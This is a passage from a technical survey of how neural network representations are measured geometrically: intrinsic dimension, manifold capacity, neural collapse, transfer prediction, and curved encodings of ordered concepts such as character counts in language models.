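For language models, the remaining argument is the one from countable prompts, which is valid but too sweeping. If the dimension is zero at every layer, no positive estimate is correct and a layerwise profile shows no real variation in dimension. Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, so a sample of 10,000 passages is far too sparse to reach the scale at which the cloud breaks up into separate points. Digital photographs are also finite in number, because each pixel takes one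 of a fixed set of values. Schulte and Rügamer exempt them on the grounds that light varies continuously and digitisation only approximates it, whereas nothing lies between two tokens. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that for images the theorem describes an idealised distribution, not the files a network processes.

The argument is therefore strongest for the convolutional networks. If the true dimension at the peak is at least 100, the input's must be too, and the lower estimates before the peak do not give the correct dimension in the limit. The later fall and the lower estimates that Ansuini and colleagues found in more accurate networks could still be real, since a Lipschitz map can lower the dimension. But there is no longer a reason to take those values at face value, because whatever raises the estimates early on could also lower them later.

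### What moves the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of the rise in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. Gride estimates rose in the early layers of all three models. In those layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1. For example, if distances of 10 and 11 grow to 20 and 21, their ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.05. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

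Schulte and Rügamer ruled out two explanations for the change in the estimates between layers. The width is 4,096 in every layer of these models, so it can't account for the change. The average cosine similarity between activations also stayed nearly constant, at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. But the average length of the activations grew through the layers in much the same pattern as the neighbour distances, and they conclude that this expansion drives the estimates.

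Expansion alone can't explain the estimates, because multiplying every activation by a constant leaves every ratio unchanged. Schulte and Rügamer's own results for convolutional networks support this objection, since activation lengths tended to shrink through the layers while the estimates still rose and fell. The estimates must instead reflect a change in the relative spacing of the points.

Their other candidate, the entropy of the spectrum, fits better. This entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank, and it rose and fell through the layers much as the estimates did in language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks. They suggest interpreting the estimates as a sign of how variance spreads across directions. A connection is plausible because spreading variance over more directions makes the distances between points more alike.

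But the estimates must reflect more than variance. Ansuini and colleagues generated Gaussian data with the same covariance as the last hidden layer of VGG-16, one of their classifiers. If TwoNN depended only on the covariance spectrum, the real and Gaussian data would have given the same estimate. Instead, the estimate for the Gaussian data was about a hundred times larger and kept growing with the sample size. In the same network, the number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance had a similar profile across layers with trained and random weights, while TwoNN's profile changed markedly with training.

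*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports another case in which the two kinds of measure disagree. Across written reasoning about law, science, code and mathematics, the MLE stayed at about 20 to 25 in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. But the number of principal components needed for 95% of the variance in legal reasoning fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. The count was also 501 for mathematics in both models, which looks like a ceiling in the calculation, so the true fall may have been larger. If the spectrum and the estimate follow similar curves across layers, that is good evidence that they respond to some of the same changes, but one can't replace the other.

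### Dimension at a finite scale

An estimate of intrinsic dimension can rise through a Lipschitz layer without any error in the estimator. For example, if 1,000 points are scattered over a strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 wide, the average gap along the strip is ten times its width, so TwoNN gives about 1. If a layer stretches the width 10,000 times, the strip becomes a square and TwoNN gives about 2. The pointwise dimension is 2 both before and after the layer, but at the scale of the sample's spacing, the points lie nearly on a line before the stretch and fill a square after it.

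Ansuini and colleagues produced this effect in a trained network. They brightened each handwritten digit by a random amount, the same for every pixel, which stretched the cloud of images along one direction. The estimate for the input dropped from about 13 to 3, although random brightness can only add a way for the images to vary. In a small network trained on the original digits, the estimate had not risen in the early layers. It did rise when the network was trained on the altered digits, about 98% of which the network still classified correctly. The early layers probably removed the brightness differences, which revealed the original variation. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) makes the same point about stretched coordinates and attributes the increases near the input to finite samples. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration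 of distance and angle* (2026) likewise accepts the theorem and notes that rising estimates can reflect distance ratios and expansion of the representation.

Facco and colleagues argued in 2017 that the limit is the wrong target. A molecule of $N$ atoms can in principle move in $3N$ directions, and with unlimited data a correct estimator would return $3N$. Most of those movements are tiny, because neighbouring atoms get in each other's way. A chemist wants the number of "soft" directions, in which the molecule can move a significant amount. Similarly, a trace of noise in every direction gives a layer's activations a pointwise dimension equal to the layer's width, whatever the network has learned.

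Dimension at a finite scale is therefore usually more useful, but it has fewer guarantees. Invertible linear maps, which the next layer's weights can often absorb, leave pointwise dimension unchanged but can change the finite-scale estimate, as with the stretched strip. Schulte and Rügamer propose that any future estimator's value should at least not rise across Lipschitz layers. That is sensible for an estimator of the limit, but it would rule out a finite-scale estimator whose value correctly rises when the strip is stretched into a square.

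Anyone reporting a finite-scale dimension also has to show it is stable over a range of scales. Cheng and colleagues did this by plotting Gride estimates against $k$ and choosing a plateau by eye, often around $k=32$. Halving or doubling $k$ barely changed the layerwise curves, so the peak isn't an artefact of one setting. However, they used the same $k$ for every layer of a given model and text collection, and the 32nd neighbour may be much farther away in one layer than in another.

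Intrinsic dimension sometimes has no stable value. Robinson and colleagues, whose test of token embeddings is described in the introduction, estimated the dimension around each token over a range of smaller radii and a range of larger ones, and got very different estimates from the two.

| Model | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii | Tokens that fail the manifold test |
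|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 389 | 14 | 68 of 50,257 |
| Llemma 7B | 4,096 | 11 | 33 of 32,016 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 | 6 | 40 of 32,016 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 108 | 5 | 54 of 50,254 |

The value of 4,096 for Llemma is the full width of the layer, so it probably means only that the slope was too steep to measure. A drop in dimension at larger radii can be normal, as with the jittered circle in the introduction. Robinson and colleagues allowed for this with a looser hypothesis that lets the slope fall, but not rise, as the radius grows. No tokens in Pythia violated this hypothesis, while 12 in GPT-2 did at smaller radii and 7 did at larger ones.

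Only about one token in a thousand fails the manifold test, so the failures would hardly affect an average over the vocabulary. Variation among the other tokens matters more. In GPT-2, the middle half of the estimates at smaller radii ran from 20 to 531. TwoNN averages the log ratios before inverting, so when dimension varies from point to point, it returns roughly the harmonic mean, which the low values dominate. A cloud with half its points on a 5-dimensional surface and half on a 50-dimensional one would get an estimate of about 9.

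## Manifold capacity: geometry measured by how easily classes separate

Manifold capacity is the number of class manifolds that a linear classifier can separate per available dimension. It depends on the manifolds' size, shape and arrangement. It uses class labels, whereas effective dimension and intrinsic dimension ignore them when computed on a whole point cloud, so those two measures cannot show whether a network has separated cats from dogs. SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky published the theory in 2018, extending earlier results about single points.

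### From points to class manifolds

A perceptron, the simplest linear classifier, takes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and checks the sign. Its weights define a flat boundary through the origin, with one group of points on each side. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of dividing $P$ points into two groups such a boundary can achieve. In $N$ dimensions, if the points have no special alignments, the count is

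$$2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible divisions. In any number of dimensions, the boundary can achieve exactly half of the divisions when $P=2N$. When $N$ is large, the achievable fraction drops abruptly around that value. With 1,000 units, a perceptron can achieve nearly every division of 1,800 points but almost none of 2,200. The perceptron's capacity is therefore two points per dimension.

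The activations for a class of photographs form a cloud of points, and the boundary has to put the whole cloud on one side. Because a dataset has a fixed number of classes, researchers remove dimensions instead of adding classes. They assign each class to one of two groups, project all the activations onto a random subspace, and check whether any boundary still separates the groups. The critical dimension, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest subspace dimension at which this works at least half the time. For $P$ classes, the capacity is $\alpha=P/N_{\text{crit}}$.

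Testing many random subspaces is slow. Earlier theory supplied formulas, but they assumed infinitely many classes with either no correlations or Gaussian ones. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, introduced a framework called GLUE that uses the measured activations directly. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, write its formula as

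$$N_{\text{crit}}=\mathbb{E}_{y,t}\Big[\min_{v}\lVert v-t\rVert^2\Big],\qquad y_c\,(v\cdot z)\ge 0\ \text{ for every activation } z \text{ in every class } c.$$

Here $t$ is a random weight vector with independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, and $y_c$ is +1 or −1 depending on the group of class $c$. $v$ is the closest weight vector to $t$ that classifies everything correctly. So $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the average squared distance from a random classifier to the nearest correct one.

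Suppose two classes are single points, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and belong to opposite groups. A correct $v$ needs a first coordinate of at least zero and a second of at most zero. Each coordinate of $t$ has the wrong sign half the time, and moving it to zero then adds 1 to the squared distance on average. Each coordinate therefore contributes 1/2, so $N_{\text{crit}}=1$ and the capacity is 2, as Cover's count implies. Classes with more spread impose more constraints on $v$, so $N_{\text{crit}}$ rises and the capacity falls.

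### Average and best cases

The accuracy of the best linear classifier can stay the same while $N_{\text{crit}}$ changes. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian classes centred at $(\mu,0)$ and $(-\mu,0)$. Both classes have standard deviation $\sigma_1$ along the first axis and $\sigma_\perp$ along the second. The best boundary is the second axis, and its accuracy depends only on $\mu/\sigma_1$. With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma_1=1$, it is 97.7% for every $\sigma_\perp$.

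If we project the classes onto a line at 45° to the first axis, the best accuracy depends on $\sigma_\perp$. When $\sigma_\perp$ is 0.1, each class is long and thin, stretched toward the other class, and the accuracy is still 97.7%. When $\sigma_\perp$ is 1, the classes are round and the accuracy drops to 92.1%. When $\sigma_\perp$ is 10, each class is wide and flat, and the accuracy is only 57.9%. The critical dimension increases with $\sigma_\perp$ because fewer random projections preserve the separation.

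Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues argue that the average case matters because a readout's direction must be learned from limited data, and because several readouts may have to use the same layer. Their argument is reasonable, but averaging makes the measure depend on the choice of coordinates. Stretching the second axis a hundredfold turns the needles into pancakes, even though the next layer's weights can cancel the stretch. Like Euclidean distance, $N_{\text{crit}}$ can therefore be compared between layers only if one accepts rotation and uniform scaling as the changes to ignore.

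### Dimension, radius and utility

GLUE also breaks the critical dimension into three parts:

$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}.$$

All three parts come from anchor points. For each random $t$, only some activations prevent $t$ from being a correct classifier. A class's anchor point is the average of its activations, weighted by how much each one contributes to the correction from $t$ to $v$. The mean of a class's anchor points over different draws of $t$ is its anchor centre, and their deviations from that centre describe the spread that matters for classification.

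The effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the size of these deviations divided by the centre's distance from the origin. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points vary. (The participation ratio and effective rank are also called "effective dimension", but they are different quantities.) For spheres at random positions and orientations, $R_{\text{eff}}$ and $D_{\text{eff}}$ equal the spheres' relative radius and dimension. Both also depend on how the classes are arranged. For example, $R_{\text{eff}}$ falls if the centres move apart.

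The utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of $N_{\text{crit}}$ that comes from variation within classes. Take two classes with a dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9. Then

$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{2\times 10}{0.9\times(1+1)}\approx 11.1,$$

and the capacity is 2/11.1, or 0.18. Variation within the classes accounts for 10 of the 11.1 dimensions. Halving the radius to 0.5 makes the bracket $1+4=5$, which cuts that contribution from 10 to 4. If the other 1.1 dimensions stay the same, $N_{\text{crit}}$ falls to 5.1 and the utility to 0.78.

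Shrinking the classes further helps less and less. At a radius of 0.1, variation within the classes contributes only about 0.2 dimensions (20/101). But two perpendicular class centres need a critical dimension of 1 even with no spread, so the utility can't be above 0.2. A low utility therefore means that a network has compressed its classes well past the point where compression makes them much easier to separate.

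Older work leaves out utility and uses the approximation $\alpha\approx(1+R^{-2})/D$. With $D=10$ and a radius of 1, this gives 0.20 instead of 0.18, which is close enough for most purposes. At a radius of 0.1 it gives 10.1, although capacity under random groupings can't exceed 2.

### Anchor points and the participation ratio

The participation ratio of a class weights all its activations equally, whereas anchor points give weight only to those at the edge of the class. The interior can be ignored because a boundary with the whole edge on one side also has the interior on that side.

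Suppose that 98 of a class's 100 activations differ from its centre by (1, 0) or (−1, 0), split evenly, and the other two differ by (0, 1) and (0, −1). The variances are 0.98 and 0.02, so the participation ratio is 1.04. If the activations were divided equally among the four positions, the participation ratio would be 2. The critical dimension and $D_{\text{eff}}$ are the same in both cases because the four corners are the same.

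Sensitivity to the two rare activations helps if they are unusual dogs that the network must still recognise, and hurts if they are labelling errors. It also makes the result depend on sample size, because a larger sample usually includes more extreme activations. Researchers therefore fix the number of activations per class, typically at 30 or 50, and average over repeated samples. The resulting values can be compared with each other, but they don't estimate the critical dimension of the full class.

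The other difference is that a class's participation ratio doesn't depend on where the other classes are. Moving the cats closer to the dogs leaves both ratios unchanged but makes the classes harder to separate and raises $N_{\text{crit}}$.

For the circle and disc from the introduction, capacity depends on how far each shape extends. A disc of radius 1.41 has the same covariance as a circle of radius 1 but extends further, so it is harder to separate from another class. A disc of radius 1 has the same capacity as the circle. Capacity can therefore differ between shapes with the same covariance, but it isn't affected by the hole in the circle.

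### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a classifier has learned its training set, the activations of each class can shrink almost to a single point. Vardan Papyan and colleagues described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. A common measure of it is

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{1}{P}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ inverts $\Sigma_B$ only along directions in which the means differ. A value of zero means complete collapse along those directions.

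Neural collapse is the limiting case of the formula for $N_{\text{crit}}$. As the radius goes to zero, $1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}$ goes to infinity and the utility goes to zero, while the critical dimension approaches the value for single points. NC1 is a narrower measure because it ignores spread in directions where the class means agree. In the needles and pancakes example, NC1 is 0.125 for every value of $\sigma_\perp$.

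The amount of compression depends on how a network was trained. *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (Kuoch, Chou and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of the ResNet-50 image network on pictures of 64 objects in eight categories. In later layers, networks trained with labels had smaller, lower-dimensional class manifolds and higher capacity than those trained without labels. Recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing, were closer to the networks trained without labels.

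### Capacity during training

A network can learn a task without changing its internal features much, by adjusting only how it reads them out. Researchers call this lazy learning, as opposed to rich learning, in which the features themselves change. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) used capacity to measure how rich the learning is. They trained two-layer networks with a scale factor that moves learning gradually from lazy to rich. Richer training led to higher capacity, and capacity distinguished the settings better than accuracy, the size of the weight changes or two measures of alignment with the labels.

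They also proved a version of this result for a large two-layer network after one step of gradient descent. In this model, accuracy increases with capacity, and capacity increases with the learning rate, which controls how much the features adapt to the task. The proof assumes a fixed random readout and a particular model of the data, so it doesn't establish that capacity tracks accuracy in deep networks trained for many steps.

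Networks with the same capacity can have different geometry. Under the approximation without utility, a radius of 1 with a dimension of 4 gives a capacity of 0.5, and so does a radius of 0.5 with a dimension of 10. Chou, Le and colleagues found a trade-off like this in recurrent networks trained on tasks from neuroscience. All the networks reached about the same capacity, but those that started with low-rank connections ended with manifolds of larger radius and smaller dimension. In VGG-11, an image classifier, the geometry kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. The class manifolds first shrank, then became more aligned, then moved apart and finally settled.

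*Two Speeds of Learning* used the critical dimension to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data quickly but its test accuracy rises only much later, and abruptly. One explanation is that the network learns lazily at first and then switches to rich learning. If so, $N_{\text{crit}}$ should stay flat until test accuracy starts to rise. To test this, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, the composition of permutations, and sparse parity (whether the number of 1s among three hidden bits is even or odd). They split each network into a readout (the last linear layer) and an encoder (everything before it).

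In every combination of task and architecture, $N_{\text{crit}}$ completed between 20% and 80% of its total drop on training data, and between 5% and 50% of its total drop on test data, before test accuracy began to rise. A measure of how well the features match the labels was higher on training data than on test data, and this gap closed as test accuracy rose. The researchers conclude that the encoder improves gradually throughout training, while the readout fits the training examples too early.

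The results are good evidence against a sudden switch on training data, but weaker evidence on test data, where in some cases as little as 5% of the improvement came before accuracy began to rise. One of the six combinations, a transformer trained on sparse parity, showed grokking in only one of three runs.

The same measurements can reveal when delayed generalisation has a less interesting cause. In an earlier example of grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, researchers greatly enlarged the initial weights and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues found that $N_{\text{crit}}$ rose early in training while linear probe accuracy fell, so the representation was getting worse. Test accuracy ended at about 80%, though a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, reaches nearly 98%. With ordinary initial weights and more images, both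 the delay and the early decline disappeared.

They found a similar pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, where test accuracy rose, fell and rose again. The critical dimension increased as accuracy fell. When the labels were correct, accuracy didn't fall and the critical dimension didn't increase.

### Predicting transfer to new classes

In the grokking experiments, a lower critical dimension went with better performance on the task the network was learning, but this doesn't show that more compression is better for other tasks. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) asked in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* whether geometry measured on a network's original classes can predict how well the network transfers to classes it has never seen.

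They trained classifiers from five families on CIFAR-10, using four learning rates, four levels of weight decay, three random seeds and two optimisers. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and reached 88% to 95% on the test images. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100, which don't overlap with those of CIFAR-10. In some tests they used ImageNet instead.

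Networks with a higher $D_{\text{eff}}$ and higher utility on CIFAR-10 transferred better. On their conference poster, Chou and colleagues give correlations with transfer performance for 16 combinations of architecture, optimiser and target dataset. These range from 0.62 to 0.95 for $D_{\text{eff}}$ and from −0.96 to 0.76 for CIFAR-10 test accuracy, so in some settings the more accurate networks tended to transfer worse.

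The per-class participation ratio did nearly as well as $D_{\text{eff}}$, or better, in 12 of the 16 settings, where its correlation was at most 0.06 lower. It did far worse in two, both trained with the AdamW optimiser, with correlations of 0.24 against 0.79 for VGG19 and 0.20 against 0.70 for EfficientNetB0. Using anchor points therefore made the prediction more reliable, but the spread of each class already contained much of the predictive information.

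Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues suggest that networks with low values have become too specialised. A network that only has to recognise cars can discard the differences between cars, but a probe for car models relies on them. The explanation applies only among networks that have learned their original task about equally well, because untrained networks also have high-dimensional class manifolds but transfer poorly.

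The researchers then tried the idea on 20 publicly available architectures trained on ImageNet, each with two sets of weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. The researchers predicted that one set would transfer better if both its $D_{\text{eff}}$ and its utility were higher by more than the combined standard errors, and otherwise made no prediction. They tested the predictions with linear probes on nine datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

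RegNet_Y_1.6GF shows the expected pattern. Its v1 weights have a higher $D_{\text{eff}}$ than its v2 weights (11.06 against 8.60) but a lower ImageNet accuracy (78.0% against 80.9%). The v1 weights were still better on eight of the nine datasets, including cars, where they scored 53.9% against 40.6%.

Overall, 92 of 126 predictions (73%) were correct, compared with the 37% that Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues report for choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy. The paper's text refers to 15 models, but its table lists 14, which matches 126 comparisons on nine datasets. The poster includes a fifteenth, a ResNeXt with five of nine predictions correct. Adding it would make the total 97 of 135, or 72%.

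The 37% also seems to come from a different set of comparisons. It equals 67 of 180, and 180 is the number of cases that all 20 architectures and nine datasets would give. The paper's table lets readers compare simple rules on the same 126 cases.

| Rule for choosing the weights | Correct choices out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Higher $D_{\text{eff}}$ and utility | 92 (73%) |
| Always v1 | 85 (67%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy (always v2) | 40 (32%) |

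Geometry clearly beats ImageNet accuracy here, but it beats the rule "always v1" by only seven cases. All seven come from WideResNet-50, the only architecture in the table for which geometry favoured v2. Eight of those nine predictions were correct, but one architecture is little evidence that geometry can predict when the newer weights are better. The cases also aren't independent, because each architecture appears nine times and eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets.

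The method failed on the largest vision transformers. It was right on only one of nine datasets for ViT-H/14 and four of nine for ViT-L/16, compared with seven for the smaller ViT-B/16. ViT-L/16 had the largest gap in $D_{\text{eff}}$ of any pair, 9.56 against 6.49, so a large difference didn't guarantee a reliable prediction. These pairs also consist of weights labelled "linear" (v1) and weights labelled "end-to-end" (v2), whereas the other pairs are two releases of the same kind.

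Other geometric measures gave results similar to those of $D_{\text{eff}}$ and utility together, and some did slightly better. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues tried alternatives including NC1 and the participation ratio, which were right 62% to 76% of the time when used alone or in pairs. When the researchers retrained whole networks on the new task instead of using probes, v1 and v2 reached similar final accuracies, though v1 sometimes learned faster at first. So the predictions matter mainly when the network stays frozen or gets little further training.

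The relationship between geometry and transfer disappeared when the researchers tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images of the same ten classes corrupted by noise, fog, pixelation and other distortions. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, although it didn't always work. This fits the explanation about specialisation, since recognising a foggy car as a car doesn't require the details that distinguish car models. Chou, Le and colleagues had seen the same contrast in 2025. As they made training extremely rich, accuracy kept improving on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped sharply.

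### Whether needing labels is a weakness

Capacity can be computed only after someone chooses the labels. Grouping the same photographs by background instead of by object would change $N_{\text{crit}}$, even though the activations stay the same. One could object that capacity therefore describes a task as much as a representation, and that it is no use when nobody knows which categories a network has learned.

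The usual reply is that a measure has to refer to a task to predict performance on one. Kuoch and colleagues have some evidence for this. They found that class manifolds were more similarly oriented in networks trained without labels than in networks trained with them. When they assigned the images to categories at random, this difference disappeared, even though the activations were the same.

The transfer results only partly support the reply. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues suspect that NC1 predicted less consistently than $D_{\text{eff}}$ in the CIFAR-10 experiments because its design was based more on mathematical intuition than on the task. But NC1 also uses labels, so using labels isn't enough to make a measure predict consistently. The participation ratio uses them only to group activations by class, and it usually predicted nearly as well as $D_{\text{eff}}$. Most of the benefit may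 come from measuring each class separately, and a smaller part from weighting the activations near the boundary.

Whether a high capacity is good depends on the task the network will face, so anyone using capacity to choose a network has to specify that task as well as the labels used for the measurement. A lower dimension makes the original classes easier to separate, but among the CIFAR-10 networks it predicted worse transfer to new classes. The stage of learning may matter too. The Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* describes research by Chung's group in which compressed representations generalise better early in learning and higher-dimensional ones do better later.

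*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends the critical dimension from categories to continuous quantities such as position or size. It requires predictions to fall within a chosen error tolerance instead of requiring correct classification, so the result also depends on that tolerance. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies capacity to concepts in language models and tracks how the concepts' separability changes during reasoning. It describes such uses as "nascent", and most of the evidence that capacity predicts anything still comes from image classifiers and small networks.

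## The curved shapes of single concepts

Manifold capacity doesn't depend on which class is which, so it wouldn't change if a network's activations for Tuesday and Friday swapped places. For concepts with an order, such as dates, counts and temperatures, researchers usually average the activations for each value and study the shape the averages form. The most detailed study of this kind is about line breaks.

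### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Many emails, court rulings and source files break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next token in such a file, a language model has to estimate whether the next word fits on the line, although its input doesn't include the length of any token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

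The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. Plotted on the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 still predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, because the curve advances steadily along one direction while it twists in others.

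### Why the curve bends through several dimensions

A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 counts. Neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be told apart despite noise, so the last count would be very far from the first. Transformers also normalise activations before reading them, which preserves mainly their direction, and the directions of points on a straight line span at most 180°, however long the line is. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would avoid both problems but use 150 dimensions.

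Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve is a compromise, in which each count is similar to its neighbours and nearly perpendicular to the rest, as far as a few dimensions allow. A loop in five dimensions shows how this works. Let the position $\theta$ on the loop have the activation

$$v(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\left(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\right).$$

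Every activation has length one, and the cosine similarity of two positions separated by $\Delta$ is $(1+2\cos\Delta+2\cos2\Delta)/5$. Positions 30° apart are at a distance of 0.71, compared with 0.52 on an ordinary circle of the same radius, so the extra dimensions make neighbours easier to distinguish. But similarity no longer falls steadily with separation. It drops from 1 to 0 at 72°, reaches about −0.25 at 108°, and rises to 0.2 at 180°.

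Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing". They found it in the average activations, in probes for each count, and in the directions of a sparse dictionary (a relative of the sparse autoencoder) trained on the model. They also reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the others. In all these cases, the curve's intrinsic dimension is still 1.

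### Comparing the count with the line width

To predict a line break, the model must compare the count $i$ with the line width $k$, which it represents on a second curve at the newline tokens. Attention heads can compare them using the dot product of a query and a key. If both quantities lay on straight lines through the origin, the score would be proportional to $i\times k$, which grows as either number grows and does not peak when the two nearly match.

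On a circle, a head's weights can rotate one curve against the other by an angle $\varphi$. The score is then

$$\cos(\theta_k-\theta_i-\varphi),$$

which is highest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do essentially this on the more complicated curves in Claude. These boundary heads put their attention on the previous newline when the count is slightly below the line width, and they do so for any line width.

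A single boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets, and their summed outputs spread the possible values along a curve in two dimensions. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a score based on this boundary ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time.

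Several heads also build the original count. In layer 0, each head's output varies almost along a straight line, but the sum of five heads' outputs is curved and predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Using eleven heads from the first two layers raises the $R^2$ to 0.97.

### What the interventions showed

Deleting the subspace that contains the count curve raised the model's prediction error substantially only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues then edited the model's internal character count on a prompt with a 50-character line limit. The last line had 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve altered whether the model broke the line.

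They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt shifted those heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most had a moderate effect and a few had a large one. Those few were mostly code delimiters, and they tended to shift the counting heads' attention too.

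Together these experiments are strong evidence that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace to count. They are weaker evidence for the exact path of the curve, because every edit inserted the average for a real count, not a point between two counts. This limitation hardly matters with 150 closely spaced counts, but it matters much more for a concept with seven values.

### Looking for the same curve in open models

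T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Most of the models had a smooth, ordered curve, though the count was easiest to read in somewhat later layers than in Claude.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
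| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (four sizes) | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The two Pythia models have nearly the same probe score and similar variance figures, but the smaller one predicts barely half as many line breaks. A clear counting curve is evidently not enough to predict line breaks, since the model also has to compare the count with the line width and the next word.

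The last column needs a null baseline, because PCA turns many sequences of points into smooth curves. Suppose the average for each count differs from the previous one by an independent random step in a space with thousands of dimensions. The $k$-th principal component of such a random walk is a cosine wave with $k$ half-cycles, and it explains about $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first three components therefore explain 83% of the variance and trace a smooth, twisting curve when plotted, and the first six explain 91%. GPT-2 falls below this baseline. Claude's 95% in six components is only a little above it, so the interventions are much better evidence than the plots.

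T-Tech also measured how fast the curve turns in the plane of the first two components, and found one full turn about every 155 positions in the three strongest models. Since all the lines were 150 characters long, this period may reflect the range of counts included in the average rather than a period built into the models. Wrapping the text at several widths would help distinguish these explanations.

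### Four more ordered concepts

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. It covered the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of table cells, and the order of magnitude of numbers. For bracket depth and table columns, one principal component captured more than 90% of the variance among the averages. Indentation in the Gemma models needed two or three components to reach 90%, and table rows needed three or four. Orders of magnitude needed four or five in all three models and showed no clear progression from small to large.

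They suggest that a clean one-dimensional curve appears when the value can be read from the token alone. That is doubtful for brackets, because an opening bracket can occur at any depth, and its depth depends on the earlier text. The bracket curve is also questionable. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 has a distinct direction, while the directions for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One separate point and a tight cluster will always lie close to a line, so a first principal component that explains over 90% of the variance doesn't show that the depths are in order. The probes for bracket depth had at least 99% accuracy on their training data but only 53–57% on new data.

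For each attention head, Bassi and Tomar also computed a twist score, which is 1 minus the correlation between the distances among the averages before and after applying the head's query weights. The highest score for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. The highest-scoring heads in Qwen kept the indentation levels roughly in order but scrambled the orders of magnitude. An outlier dimension could also explain the high scores. In Qwen's middle layers, the first component's share of the variance jumps to nearly 100% for indentation and reaches 95% even for the disordered magnitudes. If one huge unit dominates the original distances and the query weights filter it out, the twist score will be high whatever the head does with the concept.

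Swapping the top three directions between tokens with different values made the probes far less accurate, while swapping random directions usually had little effect. Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that this result shows where the information is, but not whether the model's output depends on it.

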